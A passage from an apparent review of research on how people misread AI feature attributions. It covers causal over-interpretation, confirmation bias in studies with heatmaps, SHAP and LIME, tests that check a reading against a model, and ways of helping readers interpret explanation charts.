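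Writing an explanation alone lowered the average rating in the supervised group, but not significantly in the online group, who spent much less time on it. The online group's average barely changed until they saw their results, so answering the questions, mostly incorrectly, had not made them much less confident.

The supervised group averaged 2.85 correct answers out of eight and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 for guessing. Participants chose one of five ranges for the predicted risk in six of the questions, and picked which of three applicants had the highest or lowest risk in the other two. Their answers were off by slightly more than one option on average, so they had learned something. But every participant saw the SHAP scores before the questions, so it's unclear from this study how much they learned from the scores rather than from the predictions or from trying out imaginary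 applicants.

Six people in the supervised group thought aloud while they explored the table, which let Chromik and colleagues see how they formed general rules. One looked for "global heuristics that always apply". Another decided that credit history affected the prediction independently of the other columns, then loaded more rows and found an exception. All six noticed at some point that columns interacted, but they often misjudged how much. For example, someone might remember that self-employed people in rural areas were high-risk but miss that gender had also mattered in those cases.

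Some participants also assumed that a column always affected the prediction in the same direction. They expected, for example, that more dependants would always raise the risk or always lower it. When they saw a case that contradicted this, they called the AI's behaviour "illogical". The model was consistent, but its effects were more complicated than they had assumed.

A person who compares attributions across many varied cases may correctly learn that a model usually relies on credit history. Users over-read when they treat a few scores as a rule without checking whether it holds for other cases.

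### From the model to the world

Someone who knows how a model's output would respond to a new value may still not know what would happen if that value changed in real life. A model can make good predictions from columns that are only correlated with the outcome. Suppose a model of heart-attack risk has a column for whether a patient takes blood pressure medication. Doctors prescribe the medication to people who are already at risk, so the model may have learned that patients who take it have more heart attacks. A faithful attribution would then give the medication a positive score, and changing the entry from "yes" to "no" would lower the prediction, even though a patient who stopped taking the medication could be in more danger.

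People are most likely to make this inference about columns they can act on, such as weight, exercise or the size of a house. They are less likely to make it from a heatmap over a photograph of a bird, because they have no reason to think about changing the bird.

Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) saw people draw causal conclusions in *EUCA*, an interview study of 32 adults in Vancouver who had no technical knowledge of AI. The participants considered how they would use AI to price a house, assess their risk of diabetes, choose a self-driving car or study birds for an exam. They chose from printed cards showing different kinds of explanation, including feature attributions. All of them understood the attributions intuitively, and they selected attributions in 143 of 248 cases.

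Some participants interpreted the attributions as causal, usually when they wanted to improve the predicted outcome. One person saw that body weight mattered more than exercise for predicted diabetes risk and said, "I think I will focus on changing what I ate", instead of going to the gym every day. Another said that the chart would let people "target the biggest factors".

The conclusion about exercise is wrong for two reasons. The chart compared the contributions of weight and exercise to a prediction, not how much a realistic change in either would help. It also listed them separately, although exercise can affect weight. A third participant made a similar mistake by planning to focus on blood sugar because calorie intake had a smaller score. How much people eat can affect their blood sugar, so a small score for calories doesn't mean eating less would have little effect.

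The interviews show how easily a person who wants advice can treat an attribution as a list of things to change. They cannot show how common this mistake is, because Jin and colleagues do not report how many people made causal inferences, the cards contained made-up examples instead of a real model's scores, and the diabetes scenario asked people how they could lower their risk.

Jin and colleagues advise designers to warn people that changing an important feature may not change the outcome in the real world. Xuan and colleagues doubt that warnings would be enough, because nobody could list everything an explanation leaves out. They suggest pairing explanations that fill each other's gaps. Neither group tested its suggestion.

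## Confirmation bias in reading attributions

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief, or to interpret evidence as supporting it. *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match* (Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza et al., 2023) gives the example of a doctor who uses a model to diagnose metabolic disorders from medical images. Several heatmaps highlight fat build-up in the liver. The doctor recognises this as fatty liver, a well-known condition, and concludes that the model has learned to detect it too. But the heatmaps would also fit a model that responds to the brightness or texture of the same area.

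The doctor over-read the heatmaps by inferring a concept from a highlighted location. This is also confirmation bias if the doctor accepted the reading because it agreed with medical knowledge, and would have been more sceptical of an equally clear heatmap that highlighted, say, the spine.

### What counts as confirmation bias

Cinà and colleagues credit the psychologist Peter Wason with first describing confirmation bias. In 1960, Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule. The participants tried to discover the rule by proposing other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each set followed it. Many guessed "numbers that go up by two", tried only sets such as 8, 10, 12, and grew confident because every set fitted. The actual rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have shown them that their guess was too narrow.

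Later psychologists broadened the term to cover how people interpret evidence as well as how they search for it. A 1998 review by Raymond Nickerson defines confirmation bias as "seeking or interpreting of evidence in ways that are partial to existing beliefs" (quoted in Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022, *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*).

Other habits can resemble confirmation bias. Someone who accepts every prediction an AI makes is too trusting, but isn't favouring their own beliefs, since they also accept predictions that contradict those beliefs. Someone who rates an explanation highly because it resembles what a person would say is judging its plausibility, and that rating needn't affect what they conclude about the model.

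Using prior knowledge is not a bias either. Bayes' rule, the standard account of how evidence should change a belief, gives prior knowledge a definite role:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence if the belief is true})}{P(\text{evidence if the belief is false})}$$

Suppose a doctor thinks there is an 80% chance that a model detects fatty liver, which is odds of 4 to 1. A heatmap that is twice as likely if this belief is true as if it is false should raise the odds to 8 to 1, or 89%. One that is half as likely should lower the original odds to 2 to 1, or 67%. The doctor can reasonably still think the belief is probably true after seeing the conflicting heatmap. A biased doctor would move to 89% after the agreeing heatmap but dismiss the conflicting one and stay near 80%.

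A doctor can reasonably trust strange heatmaps less than ordinary ones in some cases, because attribution methods sometimes fail. A heatmap that highlights the edge of the scanner bed, for example, may mean the method failed.

To show confirmation bias, an experiment has to measure what people believed before they saw the attribution, and compare how far their beliefs move after agreeing and conflicting attributions of similar strength. If the question is whether the bias makes people misread attributions, the beliefs have to be about the model. Cinà and colleagues describe empirical research on the subject as scarce, and most of the studies they and others cite meet only some of these requirements.

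### Accepting predictions that come with an explanation

The best-known evidence from images is *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), which reports 19 studies with 50 online participants each. The studies tested heatmaps from Grad-CAM and from BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small areas of a picture. They also tested ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, networks that compare parts of a picture with *prototypes*, small patches of training photographs. A ProtoPNet explanation shows a patch of the new photograph beside the prototype it supposedly resembles.

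In the *agreement task*, participants saw a photograph, one prediction and its explanation, and judged whether the prediction was correct. The researchers hid the label names so that participants would have to rely on the explanation.

| Explanation | Photographs | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | Birds | 75.6% | 57.6% |
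| ProtoPNet | Birds | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | Birds | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| Grad-CAM | ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| BagNet | ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% |

Participants accepted about 60% of the wrong predictions, which Kim and colleagues call confirmation bias. But the researchers did not ask participants about their prior beliefs. Most participants were not bird experts, and people can hardly have an opinion about whether a bird belongs to a species they don't know. Their only relevant prior belief was probably that AI systems are usually right, and acting on that belief is general acceptance of AI predictions rather than confirmation bias.

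The study also had no group without explanations, so it can't show that the explanations made people more accepting. Kim and colleagues reasonably left out such a group, because participants with neither a label nor an explanation would have had nothing to judge.

In the *distinction task*, participants saw four possible predictions for the same photograph, each with its own explanation, and tried to pick the correct one. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Kim and colleagues expected this task to reduce confirmation bias, because people had to compare several explanations instead of approving one.

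When the network classified the bird correctly, people picked the right prediction 71.2% of the time with Grad-CAM, 54.5% with ProtoPNet, 45.6% with BagNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree. In the agreement task, Grad-CAM heatmaps barely helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones. People may notice more in a heatmap when they can compare it with others, but the two tasks differ too much to be sure.

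When the network was wrong, people's accuracy with Grad-CAM fell to 26.4%, about the same as guessing. Yet they could tell which of the four labels the network had chosen 53.6% of the time. The heatmaps helped people somewhat in identifying the network's choice, but not in judging whether it was right. The analysis by Chen and colleagues would predict this result for people who know little about birds.

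Participants also rated how similar the patches in the prototype explanations looked. For ProtoTree, their ratings barely correlated with the network's similarity scores (a correlation of 0.06). A viewer who thinks two matched patches "both have a striped wing" may well be naming a resemblance that played no part in the match. A study of confirmation bias would have to test whether people do this more readily when they already expect the network to look at wings.

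### Comparing a heatmap with one's own

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) come closer to the standard in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* because they measured what people expected. They propose that people assume an AI will classify a picture as they would themselves, and that people compare the heatmap they see with the one they would have drawn.

The experiment used 89 photographs, and a network had misclassified 59 of them. Participants saw each photograph with two labels, the true one and an alternative, and chose the one they thought the network had given. For misclassified photographs, the alternative was the network's actual answer. Forty-one people saw no heatmaps, and their answers served as the measure of prior belief. They chose the true label in 73% of trials, although the network had been right on only 34% of the photographs. Another 46 people saw a heatmap for each prediction.

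Other participants drew around the parts of each photograph that they considered important for one label or the other. The theory combines their drawings with the prior beliefs using Bayes' rule. For two labels, A and B, it comes to

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{heatmap})}{P(B \mid \text{heatmap})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times e^{\lambda (s_A - s_B)}$$

where *s_A* is how similar the heatmap is to the average drawing for label A, *s_B* is the same for label B, and λ is how strongly people respond to the difference. If the heatmap looks more like the drawing for A, people move towards A. In one photograph, people without a heatmap thought the network had answered "toaster", but the heatmap convinced them that it had answered "quill", which was correct.

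The theory's predictions for individual photographs had a rank correlation of .86 with people's answers. They were also significantly closer to those answers than the predictions of a version that used only prior beliefs, so people were responding to the heatmaps and not just repeating their assumptions.

Heatmaps helped most when people's expectations were wrong. They improved people's predictions of the network's answer by about 14 percentage points when the network was wrong, but worsened them by about 3 points when it was right. Participants evidently did not explain away heatmaps that conflicted with the true label, as people with a strong confirmation bias would have.

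A weaker bias could still be present. Yang and colleagues used one value of λ for all heatmaps, which assumes that people respond equally to heatmaps that agree with their prior beliefs and heatmaps that conflict with them. Fitting a separate value for each kind would test that assumption. The prior beliefs were also averages from a different group of people, so the data can't show how one person's belief changed.

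The theory suggests how expectations could mislead people even if they weigh evidence without bias. Readers judge a heatmap by how closely it resembles what a person would draw, but a network may highlight the same area for different reasons. A heatmap over a dog's snout would push people towards "husky" even if the software had made it for "flute", as in Rudin's example. Heatmaps made people's predictions worse for 33 of the 89 photographs.

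### Explanations that look human

If people judge heatmaps by comparing them with their own, they should also prefer explanations that people made. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, found such a preference with text. They asked 40 people to answer questions about short passages and explain their answers, in some cases by highlighting words. Another 136 people then judged whether answers to such questions were correct. Each group saw either highlights by humans, highlights computed from a language model, a written explanation or no explanation. The researchers told everyone in these groups that an AI had produced the answers and any explanations.

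Participants rated the human highlights as more helpful than the computed ones, even though the human highlights contained no information about the language model. The two kinds of highlights overlapped by only 22 to 24% on the researchers' measure, even when the person and the model were both right or both wrong.

Participants' ratings of the explanations were a poor guide to how accurately they judged the answers. Accuracy did not differ significantly between explanation types, and participants who were more trusting and satisfied tended to judge fewer answers correctly. Integrated Gradients got the lowest ratings for helpfulness, quality, satisfaction and trust, but its users had the highest average accuracy. This mismatch arose partly because half of the answers were wrong, so a trusting person was bound to do badly.

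One question was which title Genghis Khan received posthumously. The model answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty" instead of the correct title, Khagan, which appears earlier in the passage. The computed highlights included the words "posthumously declared", which come just before the model's answer in the passage. Someone who checks whether the highlighted words look relevant will see "posthumously", which is also in the question, and may accept the answer.

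Pafla and colleagues call this habit *explanation confirmation bias*. They suggest that people use their own sense of what is relevant as a shortcut for evaluating an explanation. This fits the theory of Yang and colleagues, but participants never recorded which words they expected to see. The study shows that people think better of human-looking highlights, not that a prior belief changed what anyone concluded about the model.

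### Property prices

The most direct evidence of confirmation bias comes from tabular data. In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) recruited 153 German property professionals with the help of an industry association. The apartments in the study differed in city (Frankfurt or Cologne), whether they had a balcony, and the number of Green party voters in the district.

The experts first used sliders to enter how much they believed each characteristic raised or lowered the price per square metre, and rated their confidence. They then estimated prices for eight other apartments. One group had no help, another saw an AI's predictions, and a third saw the predictions with SHAP values in euros. Finally, all the experts entered their beliefs again without help.

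Experts who had seen SHAP values changed their beliefs by an average of €299. Experts in each of the other two groups changed theirs by about €165 on average, so seeing predictions alone made no difference.

Bauer and colleagues counted a SHAP value as agreeing with an expert's belief if both had the same sign, which was true about half the time. They estimated how strongly the experts' final beliefs followed the SHAP values, accounting for the experts' initial beliefs. The table shows these estimates as the difference in final belief associated with a €1,000 difference in SHAP value.

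| Initial belief | When SHAP conflicted | When SHAP agreed |
|---|---|---|
| All beliefs | €303 | €469 |
| Held with low confidence | €344 | €451 |
| Held with high confidence | €145 | €446 |

The experts responded about 50% more strongly to SHAP values that agreed with their beliefs than to values that disagreed. When they held a belief with high confidence, the response was about three times as strong, but for other beliefs the difference was not statistically significant. Psychologists have also found in other settings that the bias is strongest for firmly held beliefs. However, the difference between the two confidence levels is uncertain, since a rough calculation from the published errors puts it at €194 with a margin of about €240.

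Bauer and colleagues argue that someone who followed Bayes' rule would give an explanation the same weight whether or not it agreed with their beliefs. That is true if the person knows how reliable the AI is, but an expert who is unsure could reasonably take a surprising SHAP value as a sign that the AI is unreliable, especially when confident in their own belief. The results are consistent with this reasoning as well as with confirmation bias.

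Defining agreement by sign is also crude. If an expert thinks a balcony adds €100, a SHAP value of +€650 counts as agreeing, although it is €550 away from the expert's estimate, while a value of −€50 counts as conflicting, although it is only €150 away.

The more serious limitation for the question of misreading is that the study measured beliefs about prices rather than about the model. An expert who sees that the model lowers its prediction for apartments with a balcony, but still believes that balconies raise prices, may have understood the attribution and think the model is wrong. An expert who takes the SHAP value as a fact about the market has drawn a conclusion that the attribution doesn't support.

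Some experts also seem to have applied what they saw in the SHAP values to a very different housing market. Everyone priced the last apartment, in the eastern German city of Chemnitz, without help. When the apartment was in an area where few people voted Green, experts who had seen SHAP values for Frankfurt and Cologne estimated an average of €3,140 per square metre, compared with €4,752 for the group that had never had help.

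### Lending to strangers

In another experiment, Bauer and colleagues asked 607 laypeople to decide whether to lend money to strangers described by ten personality traits and other characteristics. Participants first decided on their own, then with an AI's predictions, and then on their own again. Some also saw LIME scores with the predictions.

Without help, participants relied most on how agreeable a borrower was, but LIME gave this trait almost no weight. They relied on it less while they could see LIME's scores, then went back to it afterwards. The scores also linked competitiveness to a lower chance of repayment and patience to a higher one, as participants had already tended to assume. Participants relied more on both of these traits from then on.

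This looks like confirmation bias, but the agreeing and conflicting evidence differed in strength. Competitiveness and patience had long bars, while the evidence against agreeableness was a bar close to zero. People may learn more from a long bar than from a very short one.

The lasting changes did not improve participants' decisions. In the final round, participants who had seen LIME scores made the more profitable choice 56.5% of the time, compared with 62.7% for those who had seen only predictions. The LIME group had become too suspicious of the most competitive borrowers, whom they had already distrusted at the start.

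### Assessing job seekers

Wan and colleagues studied attributions in use at a European country's public employment agency. From October 2019 to June 2020, a model rated newly registered job seekers as having a low, medium or high risk of being out of work for at least a year. Counsellors could keep or change the rating, and then stated their confidence in the final rating on a scale from 1 to 5. Counsellors in three job centres also saw the six features with the largest SHAP contributions in the relevant direction, or three in each direction for a medium rating. Those in three other centres saw no explanation.

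The researchers inferred counsellors' beliefs from their final ratings rather than asking about them directly. They found the seven features that best predicted the ratings, such as age and whether the person received a social integration subsidy, and tested whether showing SHAP raised confidence more when its list contained at least four of them.

It did, by 0.28 points compared with cases in which the list contained none of them. The difference shrank to 0.08 when the comparison included cases with one such feature, and to 0.03 when it included cases with two. Most of these effects are small on a five-point scale, but they could matter when an agency chooses between people. Wan and colleagues imagine an employer comparing two applicants with the same predicted performance. If one prediction is attributed to a PhD and the other to an online certificate, an employer who values PhDs will feel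 surer about the first applicant.

The study's weak point is that it inferred counsellors' beliefs from final ratings they gave after seeing the model's rating, so the seven features partly reflect what the model relied on. The overlap measure also counted only which features appeared on the list, not whether each pushed the rating in the direction the counsellor expected. Random assignment covered only six job centres, so local differences could have affected the result, although Wan and colleagues point out that the effect grew with the overlap, as their explanation predicts.

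*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024), a later paper, almost certainly describes the same experiment. The dates, the six job centres, the type of model, the six SHAP features and the confidence scale all match, and three of the researchers are the same. The two papers should therefore count as one piece of evidence, but the later one covers conflicting beliefs and whether the ratings proved correct.

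The conflict was over university education. The model tended to give graduates a higher risk, whereas counsellors who saw no explanations tended to lower graduates' ratings. Among 5,728 cases that the model had rated as high-risk, showing SHAP reduced the accuracy of the final ratings by about 10 percentage points more when university education was on the list than when it was not. Most of this loss came from cases in which counsellors changed the model's rating.

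Counsellors seem to have rejected evidence that contradicted them, which fits confirmation bias, but their confidence fits it less well. People who dismiss conflicting evidence should feel sure of themselves when they overrule it. Yet when university education was on the list, seeing the explanation made counsellors slightly less confident if they changed the model's rating, by about 0.06 points, and more confident if they kept it, by about 0.17 points. When university education was not on the list, seeing the explanation made counsellors who changed the rating more confident, by about 0.10 points. Wan and colleagues suggest instead that the list drew attention to the disagreement and away from other relevant features.

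The loss of accuracy also doesn't prove that the counsellors' belief was unreasonable. The study covered people looking for work during the pandemic, and the researchers acknowledge that in other circumstances counsellors may have useful information that the model lacks. As with the property experts, a counsellor who overruled the model may have understood the attribution correctly.

### Is unclear meaning the main source?

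Cinà and colleagues call high-level features "the main source of confirmation bias", because readers have to work out for themselves what a group of pixels represents. But the two empirical studies they cite as finding the bias, by Bauer and colleagues and by Wan and colleagues, both used table columns with predefined meanings. No image study described here has measured individual beliefs and compared how people respond to heatmaps that agree or conflict with those beliefs. The evidence therefore shows that a clear column name does not prevent the bias, but not whether it is stronger with tables or with images.

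Prior beliefs may even have more influence when a feature's meaning is clear. A property expert has an opinion about balconies before seeing any SHAP value, as does a counsellor about university degrees. Jalali and colleagues hid the real column names because nobody has an opinion about "F4". In the income experiment by Chen and colleagues, people who saw real column names agreed with the AI less often than those who saw only "feature A" and "feature B".

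When the meaning of an attribution is unclear, users can read their existing beliefs into it. A SHAP value of −€600 for a balcony conflicts with an expert's belief that balconies add €300, so the expert has to either accept the conflict or discount it. A heatmap over the liver rules out very little, so a doctor who expects the model to detect fat and one who expects it to detect scarring can both see what they expect. By Bayes' rule, a heatmap that would look much the same under either explanation should barely change either doctor's mind, but each may feel that it has confirmed their view.

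Bauer and colleagues could compare SHAP values that agreed with people's expectations with ones that conflicted because everyone could tell which was which. With heatmaps, readers may never notice a conflict, so the same comparison could miss the bias. A better test for images would give groups of people different expectations about a network, show them all the same heatmap, and ask what the network had detected. If each group reported what it expected, its answer would have come from the expectation rather than the heatmap. Doctors who reported damage in healthy eyes after seeing coloured heatmaps may also have seen what they expected, but that study did not record their expectations.

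Tables can be ambiguous in this way too, because readers may know what a column represents without understanding its score. If participants in the house-price quiz used common sense to decide which way the price would move, they interpreted the score through what they already believed, as the doctor did with a patch of liver.

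## Checking a reading against the model

A doctor who thinks a model detects fatty liver can test that belief by writing down what the heatmaps should look like if it is true, then counting how many match. The count can show that the belief is wrong, which a single heatmap highlighting the liver can hardly do.

In *ExSum*, Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) studied a model that judges whether a sentence from a film review is positive. They tested the belief that the model generally gives very positive words high SHAP scores. A reader might form this belief from one sentence in which "memorable" had the highest score, 0.48. They expressed it as the rule that every word more positive than "memorable", such as "flawless" or "charming", scores between 0.48 and 1. The rule held for only 3.1% of the words it covered. Widening the range to between −0.01 and 1 made it hold for about 90% of them. But about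 71% of all words, positive or not, score in that range, so a reader learns very little from the wider rule.

Words, like table columns, have their own meaning, so software can look up which words are positive. In *Fixing confirmation bias* (revised in 2024), Cinà and colleagues adapted the approach to high-level features, such as an object that occupies different pixels in each photograph.

### Turning a reading into a test

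Their example is a model that sorts photographs of roads into safe and dangerous situations. Suppose someone who has looked at a few heatmaps thinks the model relies on the zebra crossing when a pedestrian is present. The person first restates this in the form "if A holds, the explanation shows B". A might be that the photograph contains both a pedestrian and a zebra crossing, and B that a box around the crossing contains at least 80% of the image's total attribution.

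*Validity*, a measure from *ExSum*, is the proportion of cases meeting A that also meet B:

$$\text{validity} = P(B \mid A)$$

Validity treats a near miss like a complete failure, so Cinà and colleagues add two measures based on the distance from a reference explanation, which comes from a case where the reading holds. For heatmaps, the distance between case *i* and the reference *c* is

$$d(e_i, e_c) = |s_i - s_c|$$

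where *s* is the share of the attribution that falls inside the box. The *median distance* is small if most explanations resemble the reference. The *AUC* (area under the curve) measures how well the distance separates the cases that meet B from those that do not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen case that meets B is closer to the reference than a randomly chosen case that does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

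Suppose five photographs meet A, and the first is the reference.

| Photograph | Share on the crossing | Meets B (at least 80%) | Distance from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | yes | 0 |
| 2 | 82% | yes | 0.03 |
| 3 | 78% | no | 0.07 |
| 4 | 40% | no | 0.45 |
| 5 | 10% | no | 0.75 |

Two of the five photographs meet B, so the validity is 0.4. The median of the five distances is 0.07. Both photographs that meet B are closer to the reference than any of the three that do not, so the AUC is 1.

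The median distance can change when the validity does not. If the crossing's share in the third photograph were 2% instead of 78%, the validity would still be 0.4, but the median distance would rise to 0.45. But a median distance of 0.07 and an AUC of 1 seem to strongly support a reading that fails in three photographs out of five. Cinà and colleagues report these two measures in their experiments rather than the validity, so it is hard to tell how often each reading was true.

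### Columns, shapes and vehicles

Their first experiment used invented tabular data with a known rule. The outcome depended on *x*₂ + *x*₁ when the yes-or-no column *x*₃ was 1, and on *x*₂ − *x*₁ when it was 0. The high-level feature was the combination of *x*₁ and *x*₃, because *x*₃ determines whether a high *x*₁ makes the outcome more or less likely. The researchers trained a random forest on the data and tested the reading "when *x*₁ is negative and *x*₃ is 0, *x*₁ has a positive SHAP score".

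Cinà and colleagues first calculated distances from the scores of all three columns, which gave a median distance of 0.20 and an AUC of 0.99. Some cases were far from the reference, and they traced this to *x*₂, which the reading does not mention. Leaving *x*₂ out cut the median distance to 0.09 and the AUC to 0.92. They considered this a reasonable match.

Leaving out *x*₂ made sense, but the smaller median is not evidence for the reading. The distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between the columns' scores, so removing a column cannot increase it. The median would have fallen or stayed the same whatever the model had learned. The researchers also changed the measure after seeing a disappointing result, which can reintroduce confirmation bias. Users of the test could prevent this by choosing the distance measure and the cut-off beforehand.

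The second experiment used computer-generated images of four to nine coloured squares and rectangles, exactly one of them red. A network had to label the red shape "big" or "small" compared with the others. The red shape counts as big if its area is greater than

$$T = \text{Max} - k\,(\text{Max} - \text{Min})$$

where Max and Min are the areas of the largest and smallest shapes, and *k* is a random number that averages 0.29. If the largest shape covers 1,000 pixels, the smallest covers 200 and *k* is 0.29, the cut-off is 1,000 − 0.29 × 800 = 768 pixels. The correct answer therefore depends only on the red shape, the largest and the smallest.

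The network labelled 91.5% of the test images correctly, yet little of the attribution fell on the red shape. One reading was that the red shape receives less than 5% when the network is right. Median distances from that range were typically about 6 percentage points, so in at least half of the images the red shape received no more than roughly 11%. Together, the three shapes that decide the answer tended to receive less than half of the attribution. Cinà and colleagues conclude that the network does not behave as it should and relies on spurious correlations.

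The low shares do not establish this, because the researchers did not adjust them for the size of the shapes. If a red square covers 2% of an image and receives 8% of the attribution, its pixels receive four times the average. A network also seems unlikely to be right 91.5% of the time without using the size of the red shape. Some of the evidence about a shape's size lies outside it, since the pixels just beyond its edge show where it ends. A network that compared the shapes perfectly could therefore have much of its attribution outside the boxes.

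Object size might also explain why a network trained on ordinary photographs seemed to do better. The network detected whether a photograph contained a vehicle, with 87.6% accuracy. The median distance was about 45 points both when the reference explanation gave the boxed object at least 90% of the attribution and when it gave the object less than 10%. These results imply that the object typically received around half of the attribution, which Cinà and colleagues regard as a substantial focus on the right object. But a car can fill half of a photograph, and then even a random heatmap would give it half of the attribution.

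The clearest result came from text, because the researchers had planted a bias. They trained one question-answering model on passages with the answer always in the first sentence, and another on passages with answers spread throughout. The first sentence consistently received more than half of the attribution in the biased model, but usually 10 to 20% in the other. The distance measures distinguished the two models, but so did a simple histogram of the shares. *Fishing for biases* (Deponte, 2024), a master's thesis by one of the researchers, used the same kind of experiment to compare the two measures with alternatives.

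### Limits of the test

A high AUC is partly built into the heatmap tests, because B sets a minimum, *t*, for the same share that determines the distance. Every case that fails B has a share below *t*, so its distance from the reference is more than *s_c* − *t*. A case that meets B has a distance of at most *s_c* − *t*, unless its share is higher than the reference's. The two groups can therefore overlap only if some cases have much higher shares than the reference. In the zebra-crossing example, the reference had the highest share, so the AUC had to be 1.

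A different reference can change the result substantially. Suppose B required only 30%, and the fourth photograph, with a share of 40%, were the reference. The photograph with 10% fails B, but it would be closer to the reference than the three with 78, 82 and 85%, and the AUC would be 0.25. With any of those three as the reference, the AUC would be 1. For the shape images, Cinà and colleagues use every complying case as the reference in turn and show the spread of results. They also expect the AUC to rise with the cut-off, because the cases that comply with a higher cut-off are closer together.

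The test compares a reading with the model's attributions rather than with the model itself, so it depends on the attributions being faithful to the model, as Cinà and colleagues acknowledge. They tried the test only with SHAP, and Günther, Szabados and colleagues warn in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) that SHAP values can be too unstable to be informative about a complex model. Researchers can avoid depending on attributions by changing the input and seeing what the model does, as Atrey and colleagues did with video games.

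The boxes measure only where the attribution falls, so a match doesn't show whether the model recognises zebra crossings or responds to any white stripes on a dark surface. A useful test would include cases that separate the two, such as white stripes that are not a crossing or, for the doctor, bright livers without fat. The form "if A, then B" allows for such tests, but none of the image experiments included one.

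The experiments had no human participants, so they don't show that people who use the test become less biased. The user still chooses the reading, the cut-off and the distance. In the zebra-crossing example, lowering the cut-off from 80 to 75% would raise the validity from 0.4 to 0.6. Cinà and colleagues recommend testing different versions of a reading because the results can depend on its exact wording. That is sensible if people report every version, but reporting only the best one can make a weak reading look strong.

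### Telling readers what a chart leaves out

Most people who see an attribution can't run this test, because it requires access to the model and many labelled cases. They need help interpreting the display itself. Researchers have tested two kinds of help on people: explaining what a chart leaves out (with tabular data) and changing how the scores look (with text).

In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) work out how to choose pairs of explanations that each supply what the other leaves out. Suppose an attribution chart shows that cholesterol contributed most to a patient's predicted risk of a heart attack. The patient might conclude that lowering cholesterol alone would be enough to change the prediction. A counterfactual beside the chart might show that the smallest change that would alter it is lower blood pressure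 and more exercise. The chart would keep the patient from assuming that blood pressure and exercise had contributed most.

According to this proposal, the second explanation should add new information but share enough with the first for readers to connect them. The researchers write the new information that explanation *Y* adds to explanation *X* as

$$IG(Y, X) = H(Y) - I(X;Y)$$

where *H(Y)* is the amount of understandable information in *Y*, and *I(X;Y)* is the overlap between the two. They suggest estimating the amount of information from such things as an explanation's length, but they calculated no values and left user studies to future work.

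*Explanation Navigator*, a later study by two of the same researchers and a colleague, tested the idea in interviews with nine people. They first examined three explanations of a credit decision one at a time: a SHAP chart, a counterfactual, and curves of how the prediction changes. Everyone mistakenly used the curves to rank the columns by importance. They then saw all three explanations together, which gave them the information they had been missing, but many kept their earlier misinterpretations. When the SHAP chart seemed to agree with one person's ranking, the person took it as proof that the curves could be used that way. Adding an explanation can therefore lead to confirmation bias.

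The researchers then built a chatbot that first tells users why the current explanation can't answer their question and then shows them one that can. They tested it online with 316 people, who saw either SHAP charts or curves. One group had only the explanation and a short note about it. A second group used a version of the chatbot that pointed out the explanation's limits but offered no alternative, and a third used the full version. Chatbot users had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. For six of the questions, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

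| Help received | Correct when the SHAP chart had the answer | Correct when the SHAP chart did not | Correct when the curves did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the note | 67.6% | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Limits pointed out | 79.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Limits pointed out, second explanation shown | 80.4% | 65.7% | 60.6% |

These are large improvements. The chatbot users did not do worse on the questions that the chart could answer, so they had not simply learned to answer "cannot tell" more often.

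Practice may account for part of the gain. Chatbot users spent about 16 minutes on the study and asked about 12 questions, while the group without a chatbot spent 10 minutes. The evidence that pairing alone is not enough comes from the nine interviews, because every online group that saw a second explanation also learned about the limits of the first. Even with the full chatbot, people missed about a third of the SHAP chart's limits in a test straight afterwards.

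Pointing out the limits without offering another explanation also made people rate the SHAP chart as less detailed. A company might therefore be reluctant to point out the limits, even though doing so helps people read the chart correctly.

Günther and colleagues want to make providers responsible for explaining how to read an explanation. Their *explanation cards* list the conclusions that are valid for a particular model and case. One example card advises a rejected loan applicant to build up savings of 100 Deutschmarks. It adds that higher savings would also work, as long as the applicant does not open a checking account, but that a new job or more dependants might change the decision. To write a card, the provider has to work out mathematically how stable the explanation is, and doing so can also reveal that a simple reading would be wrong. Günther and colleagues base their argument for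 the cards on these mathematical guarantees, not on a user study.

### Changing how the scores look

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested whether people perceive the scores themselves correctly. They showed 50 online workers 150 short sentences from reviews, with the words shaded in red to show their supposed importance to a model. For each sentence, participants rated how important one word had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers assigned the shades at random, so any effect of the words on the ratings had to come from the reader or the display.

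The shade had by far the strongest effect on ratings, but they also rose with a word's length up to about eight letters, perhaps because longer words had a larger coloured area. Strongly positive or negative words also got higher ratings, apparently because people mixed in their own views about which words should matter. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because they couldn't see why it would be important.

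Unlike the studies of property prices and job seekers, this one asked people what had mattered to the model, so it is more direct evidence that expectations can change how people read a score. But the researchers did not record each person's expectations, and the effect of positive and negative words was not significant in a later study with real attributions. The effect of word length was more consistent, appearing again in that study and in a German version with 25 people.

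The later study compared two remedies. Sixty people rated words with Integrated Gradients scores, which they saw as ordinary colours, corrected colours or bars. To correct the colours, the researchers used a statistical model of the earlier ratings to predict how important each word would seem. They estimated the bias for a word as

$$b = p - p_{\text{ref}}$$

where *p* is the predicted importance of the word with its current shade, and *p*<sub>ref</sub> is the predicted importance of the same shade in a neutral context. The software lightens words with a positive bias and darkens words with a negative one. It goes through the sentence repeatedly, because changing one word's shade affects how the others compare with it.

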